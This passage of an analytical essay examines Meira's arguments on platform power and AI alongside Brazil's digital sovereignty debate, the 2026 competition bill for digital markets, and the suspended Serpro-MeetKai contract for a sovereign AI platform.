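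César Bolaño is a retired professor at the Federal University of Sergipe, which publishes *Eptic*. In *Regulação de plataformas para um projeto nacional de desenvolvimento*, Bolaño (2023) argues that rules on online content may be futile unless Brazil also develops its own platforms. He cites China and Brazilian health initiatives as evidence that this is possible. The essay came out in May 2023, two months after Meira's booklet. Both men want Brazilians to build platforms, but Meira addresses companies that want to survive, while Bolaño proposes a project for the country.

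The history of search supports Bolaño's worry, since private founders had good reasons to sell. His Chinese example is less helpful because Chiarini attributes China's path to state-led protectionism, while Brazil has let foreign platforms compete. A national search engine launched now would have to draw users away from a service with over 95% of the market. Mais Correios shows that the Brazilian state can open a marketplace, but the state must still attract buyers and sellers to it, which is the problem Meira describes for any empty platform.

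Researchers have also tried to measure sovereignty with an index that rates a country's independence in data, infrastructure, governance and capability. The index shows dependence that a count of companies misses. For example, the IPEA data classify a Brazilian-owned marketplace as domestic even if it rents its servers from Amazon. The article that introduced the index describes Brazil's position as fragile and recommends investing more and cooperating with other countries such as China. Cooperation would reduce dependence on American suppliers, but it could create a new dependence unless Brazil learned to run the systems itself.

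The federal government has the same difficulty. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital*, a November 2026 report, found that public services still relied on Amazon, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei, often through contracts arranged by Brazilian state companies. The contracts don't always make clear who controls the technology or how much each supplier receives. In June 2026, CyberBRICS's *Sumario Executivo Soberania Digital* listed Brazil's strengths, including a qualified scientific community, a diverse industrial base and advanced laws on data protection and internet rights. The weaknesses it listed included low spending on research, fragmented institutions and gaps in fields such as semiconductors. Meira has spent much of his career on one of these problems, through the innovation centre and technology park he helped found in Recife. That work gives Brazil more engineers and companies,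 but it doesn't determine who owns the platforms they work on.

### The competition bill

Brazil is close to regulating the largest platforms. On 3 December 2026 the lower house of Congress passed the government's bill 4675/25 and sent it to the Senate. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* explains how the bill would work.

The bill would create a new unit inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to examine companies of "systemic relevance". The unit could examine a corporate group only if the group's gross annual revenue passed R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil. It would consider factors such as the group's market power from network effects, its reach into adjacent markets, its control of data and how far other businesses depend on it. Cade's tribunal would decide whether to designate the group and what special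 obligations to impose. The Finance Ministry's 2024 report on platforms had recommended a similar arrangement.

Much of that list resembles what Meira describes in his essay on network effects. He presents growth into neighbouring markets as the way a platform succeeds, while the bill treats it as a reason for supervision. The two views are compatible, since a company can earn its position fairly and then use it to keep competitors out.

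Opponents and supporters disagree about how heavy the supervision would be. In *Cade digital*, a July column in the magazine *Veja*, Machado da Costa (2026) described the proposal as an attempt to import a European model that divides opinion, and said it would make Cade a permanent supervisor of digital markets. The European Union's law applies a common list of duties to every company it designates, but Cade's interim president, Diogo Thomson de Andrade, said at a hearing on 7 December that designation under the Brazilian bill wouldn't bring automatic obligations. He said Cade would first hold talks with the company and then fit any obligations to its business (Câmara dos Deputados, *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*).

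Cade can already punish anti-competitive conduct, but only after it happens. Andrade supports the bill because he says this has been too slow for digital markets, where large companies can take cases to court. In a market with strong network effects, a delay of several years can decide the outcome, because users have moved by the time a ruling arrives. But companies can't easily plan for flexible obligations that nobody has defined, and speakers at the hearing wanted the Senate to clarify what Cade could require and by what criteria.

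Few Brazilian companies would meet the revenue test. The earlier bill that ALAI studied had a threshold of R$70 million, about one-seventieth of the new domestic threshold. Magalu earns well over R$5 billion a year in Brazil, so Cade could examine it. But Cade seems unlikely to designate it, because Magalu gets less than a third of Mercado Livre's visits and would be hard to describe as having substantial market power. Magalu might gain if Cade restrained its larger competitors.

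Meira has made no known public statement on the bill, and the booklet predates it by more than two years. He is a director of a company that the bill could help or constrain, which would be relevant to any position he takes.

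## How does he connect AI with the power of platforms?

Meira makes AI part of his central rule. To be a platform, he writes, a company needs information systems that set it apart from competitors. Those systems depend on "large algorithms", and the company has to build them itself. A company that can't do this must take part in somebody else's ecosystem. He wrote this in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

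The essay opens with a question about how AI will affect business, behaviour, social life and politics, followed by a bland answer. Meira reveals only afterwards that ChatGPT wrote the answer, so its predictions, such as AI freeing employees for more creative work, are not his. He calls the AI of the time preliminary and experimental. He thinks that debates about artificial intelligence are really about artificial knowledge, and that intelligence may not be computable. That doubt has little bearing on market power, since a search engine can dominate a market without being intelligent.

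### Algorithms a company must write itself

Meira's examples of large algorithms include PageRank (the formula Google used to rank web pages), Facebook's timeline, Amazon's delivery routing and the credit-decision engine of the Brazilian company Neurotech. He writes that a business that runs its data through other companies' platforms isn't even a competent user of AI. He qualifies this by adding that a company should use everything available through APIs, but that whatever sets it apart should be its own.

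The bracketed version is much better advice. Magalu could rent a language model, a program that generates text, to answer buyers' questions, and write its own program to choose which warehouse sends the shoes. Competitors can rent the same model the same day, but not the program Magalu wrote. Magalu has long had an in-house lab for such work, Luizalabs, and Garcia and colleagues report that all the company's revenue now passes through its technology. They present the lab as an example of a philosophy that Meira applied as a Magalu board member, though the lab dates from 2011, six years before he joined the board.

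He also tells founders to forget any software business that depends only on code. That advice still holds, because AI now writes so much code that code alone protects a business even less than it did in 2022.

PageRank is a weaker example than it seems because it helps explain how Google got ahead, but not why it still dominates search in Brazil. Google's founders published the idea in 1998, so competitors could study it, although a patent limited copying. In August 2024 an American federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying phone and browser companies to make its search engine the default. A competitor with an equally good algorithm would still have lacked that access to users.

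### Expensive to train, cheap to rent

Meira's only comment on who can build AI is that training ChatGPT for a new set of tasks involves "astronomical" costs. He doesn't develop this into an argument about dominance, but if few companies can afford to train models, the others must get them from those few.

Since he wrote, leading models have become more expensive to train and cheaper to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than US$100 million to train. In the same month, OpenAI began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models.

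Suppose a retailer's customers ask 10 million questions a year and a rented model costs R$0.10 per question, or R$1 million a year. If training its own model cost R$50 million, the retailer would need 50 years to recover the money, even if running the model were free. If the rental price fell to a tenth, it would need 500 years. "Made by you" is therefore poor advice for almost any Brazilian company that needs a general language model.

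A third option is to use a downloadable model. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, free for most commercial uses, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since published strong downloadable models of their own. A retailer can run one of these on machines it controls and adapt it using its own catalogue and customer records. It still needs skilled staff, as Meira insists, but it doesn't have to pay for the original training. These models, along with close competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make it hard for any one developer to charge far more than the others.

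### Data as uranium

Meira largely rejects the loop that many accounts of platform power rely on, in which users produce data, the data improve the service, and the better service attracts more users. He writes that data almost never give a business an unbeatable advantage, though businesses, executives and investors assume they can, and that people greatly overestimate how much data help. The world was already producing, copying and consuming nearly 100 zettabytes a year, the capacity of about 100 billion one-terabyte disks. In his view, companies had plenty of data but no strategy for using them.

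He compares data to uranium rather than oil. A company has to mine and refine data, gather enough to produce value, and use it without leaks. The company must then guard or dispose of what remains, at great risk to itself and its customers.

Basic statistics partly supports him. Suppose 20% of buyers return a certain shoe. If a shop estimates this rate from 100 sales, its standard error (the typical size of its mistake) is four percentage points. With 10,000 sales the error falls to 0.4 points, and with a million to 0.04. The first increase helps the shop plan its stock, but the second barely improves its planning. A competitor therefore needs enough data to make a useful estimate, but not as much as the largest platform has.

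But size still helps with rare cases. If one buyer in 10,000 wants an unusual orthopaedic shoe, the smaller marketplace has one past sale to learn from and the larger one has 100. Search engines face this problem constantly, because people type many queries that hardly anyone has typed before. Meira's own examples also weaken his argument. Facebook's timeline would be useless without records of what people read, and outsiders don't have those records. An algorithm and exclusive data can be worth far more together than either is alone.

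In a passage on retail in *inteligências individual, social e artificial*, Meira, Neves and colleagues (2023) write that AI can use past purchases to personalise recommendations, which increases sales and customer satisfaction, and can forecast demand to reduce waste. A retailer with more customers would presumably do both better, but Meira and his colleagues don't make that point in the passage.

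Meira is harsher about how companies treat the people whose data they hold. He writes that profit-maximising algorithms drive almost all the computation behind social sharing and recommendation, and he calls the result a digital Wild West. He proposes two laws for any company: protect people's data, and protect people from algorithms. A company should acquire only the data it needs to serve customers and create value, and keep it no longer than necessary. A platform that followed these laws would also hold less data that its competitors lack. Garcia and colleagues summarise a related argument from his talks and interviews, that a "naive" internet has given way to one in which algorithms define and control behaviour. A company can have this power over users even when it faces strong competitors.

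### When competitors share an algorithm

Meira's most complete account of how algorithms lead to market power involves competing estate agencies that subscribe to the same pricing service. The supplier processes information about all their landlords and tenants, and its algorithm calculates the highest rents that tenants will pay, which the agencies then charge. Meira calls this arrangement, which requires no dominant platform, a digital cartel, and he calls the supplier a member of the gang.

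If only one agency raised the rent on a flat from R$2,000 to R$2,300, tenants could go to another. But if every agency follows the same recommendation, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, even if the agencies never spoke to one another. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, over very similar conduct.

This case complicates Meira's "universal law" of retail, that price-comparison software will push the margins of large online shops towards zero. Software lowers prices when buyers use it to compare sellers, but sellers can also use it to coordinate and raise prices. The outcome depends on who has the information, and a marketplace owner has information about both the buyer and the seller in every sale.

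Meira wants the law to stop uses like the rent algorithm, and he welcomes the rules on data that Europe, China and Brazil have adopted. Yet in the essay on AI he compares regulating the technology as a whole to regulating electricity in 1752, when Benjamin Franklin was experimenting with kites. The two positions are consistent if he means that governments should regulate harmful uses and not the technology itself, though he doesn't say so.

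### His later writing on AI

The ebook that Meira and four colleagues at TDS published in May 2023 moves away from competition. It proposes that people make decisions by combining individual, social and artificial intelligence, and sets out thirteen principles, including digital ethics, equality and a focus on humanity. None of the principles' titles mentions competition or the ownership of models. Meira and his colleagues worry more that people will understand less and less about how AI reaches its results, or why they should follow advice from what are ultimately information systems. The owner of a shoe shop has the same problem when the shop's listings fall in a marketplace's search results and nobody can explain why.

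By 2025 Meira's titles had turned to the effects of AI on skilled work. Garcia and colleagues list *The Red Swan of AI in Consulting*, about Meira's own trade, and a work on social, artificial and individual intelligence with almost the same title as the 2023 ebook. TDS also publishes his *the impact of artificial intelligence on software engineering* and an ebook on education, *Educação Figital Inteligente*, with both platforms and AI in its subtitle.

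These titles don't show whether he thinks AI strengthens dominant platforms. Neither does the title of *Everything Platforms*, the most natural place for such an argument. He doesn't answer the question in any known talk or column from 2025 or 2026, so the essays from the turn of 2023 remain the clearest evidence of his view.

### Models, clouds and customers

In the AI essay, Meira quotes Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, who divides the AI business into three layers: hardware, infrastructure together with foundation models, and applications. Feldman expected winners in each. The power of model makers and cloud providers, which he groups in the middle layer, has since diverged, because a company can now choose among many models but still rents most of its computing from a few cloud providers.

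Several researchers treat AI models themselves as platforms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Platform Technology* (2025) finds that generative AI resembles other platform ecosystems in many ways. In *The Platformization of Everything*, Helmond (2026) traces how platforms spread into other parts of life, from the early social web to today's AI-centred companies. *Generative AI Platforms as Institutional Catalysts of Digital Entrepreneurship*, a case study of OpenAI's ecosystem from 2020 to 2025, examines start-ups that rely on capabilities they can't replace and that the platform governs.

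Meira warns that a company which only rents AI has nothing to set it apart, whereas the case study deals with a supplier's power over those who build on its model. The premise that start-ups can't replace the model was reasonable in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 had few equals, but it is much weaker now. A shop can often switch its automated assistant to another model by changing a few settings and testing the answers.

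Changing cloud providers is harder, since a company may have to move years of records and rewrite software that relies on the old provider's services. Downloadable models don't remove this dependence, because they also need powerful processors, which many companies rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Cheaper models may even increase the cloud companies' sales by encouraging more people to use AI.

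Access to customers is a separate source of power, and many Brazilian businesses reach theirs through WhatsApp. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from the app's business service. Cade ordered Meta to suspend the rule in January 2026. A better or cheaper model would not have helped the excluded companies reach WhatsApp's users.

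AI therefore seems to strengthen incumbents most where they already own the cloud infrastructure or the channels for reaching customers. OpenAI is the main counterexample, since most people had never heard of it before ChatGPT attracted an enormous audience, but it relied on computing power from Microsoft.

### Brazil's suspended sovereign AI

Meira comes closest to a view on national AI in his search for "GRAAL", a play on the Portuguese word for grail and on *grandes algoritmos*. He proposed it in a 2012 paper and repeated it in the booklet. He writes that entrepreneurs should look for problems that need large algorithms and build services for tens or hundreds of millions of users around the world. Success would bring large returns and help balance a global computing market that American providers dominate. He would therefore counter American dominance through exports by companies elsewhere.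 He doesn't call for a state AI platform, and he has no known position on the one Brazil's government is trying to build.

*Soberania Digital no Brasil*, a discussion paper Belli wrote for the science ministry in May 2026, gives the state a larger role. It defines digital sovereignty as the ability to understand, develop and effectively regulate technology, which doesn't require a country to make everything itself. The views are Belli's and not necessarily the ministry's. Belli argues that a few global companies control cloud infrastructure, chips, computing clusters, proprietary AI systems and vast databases. Countries that depend on them face rising costs, service interruptions and foreign pressure. The paper recommends more national computing infrastructure and support for open AI models. Supporting open models is easier, since Brazil can download them but must buy advanced chips from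 abroad.

Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, tried to obtain the technology through a partnership. It invited private companies to compete for a contract to develop a national AI platform with it and share in the platform's commercial use. MeetKai Brasil beat WideLabs by 475 points to 449 and signed the contract on 27 July 2026. The plan included R$100 million of private investment.

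On 30 September, Vital do Rêgo, president of the federal audit court, suspended the contract after WideLabs questioned MeetKai's technical capacity and Serpro's selection criteria. The full court confirmed the suspension. MeetKai appealed on 8 October and submitted further arguments at the start of November. *MeetKai contesta suspensão de IA soberana* (Queiroz, 2026) reported on 3 November that the company was still trying to reverse the suspension, which is a precaution, not a final ruling on the selection.

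The main dispute is about experience and technology that originally belonged to the American company MeetKai Inc. It owns 49.9999% of MeetKai Brasil, and Brazilian partners own the rest. MeetKai says it formally transferred the assets to the Brazilian company and that Serpro's technical committee accepted the proof. It adds that it would still have won without the ten points for the disputed certifications. That would leave it ahead by 465 to 449, but the court is also examining other criteria.

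For sovereignty, the ownership figures matter less than what Serpro receives. MeetKai has promised it rights to key technologies under an irrevocable, royalty-free licence that would outlast the partnership. MeetKai's lawyers say it has already transferred source code by public deed. Queiroz points out that the documents don't show how much code this covered, and that the agreement treats MeetKai's existing technology separately from what the partners develop together. A full transfer would stop MeetKai from cutting Serpro off. But the model would soon be out of date, and Serpro would need its own engineers and many imported chips to train the next one.
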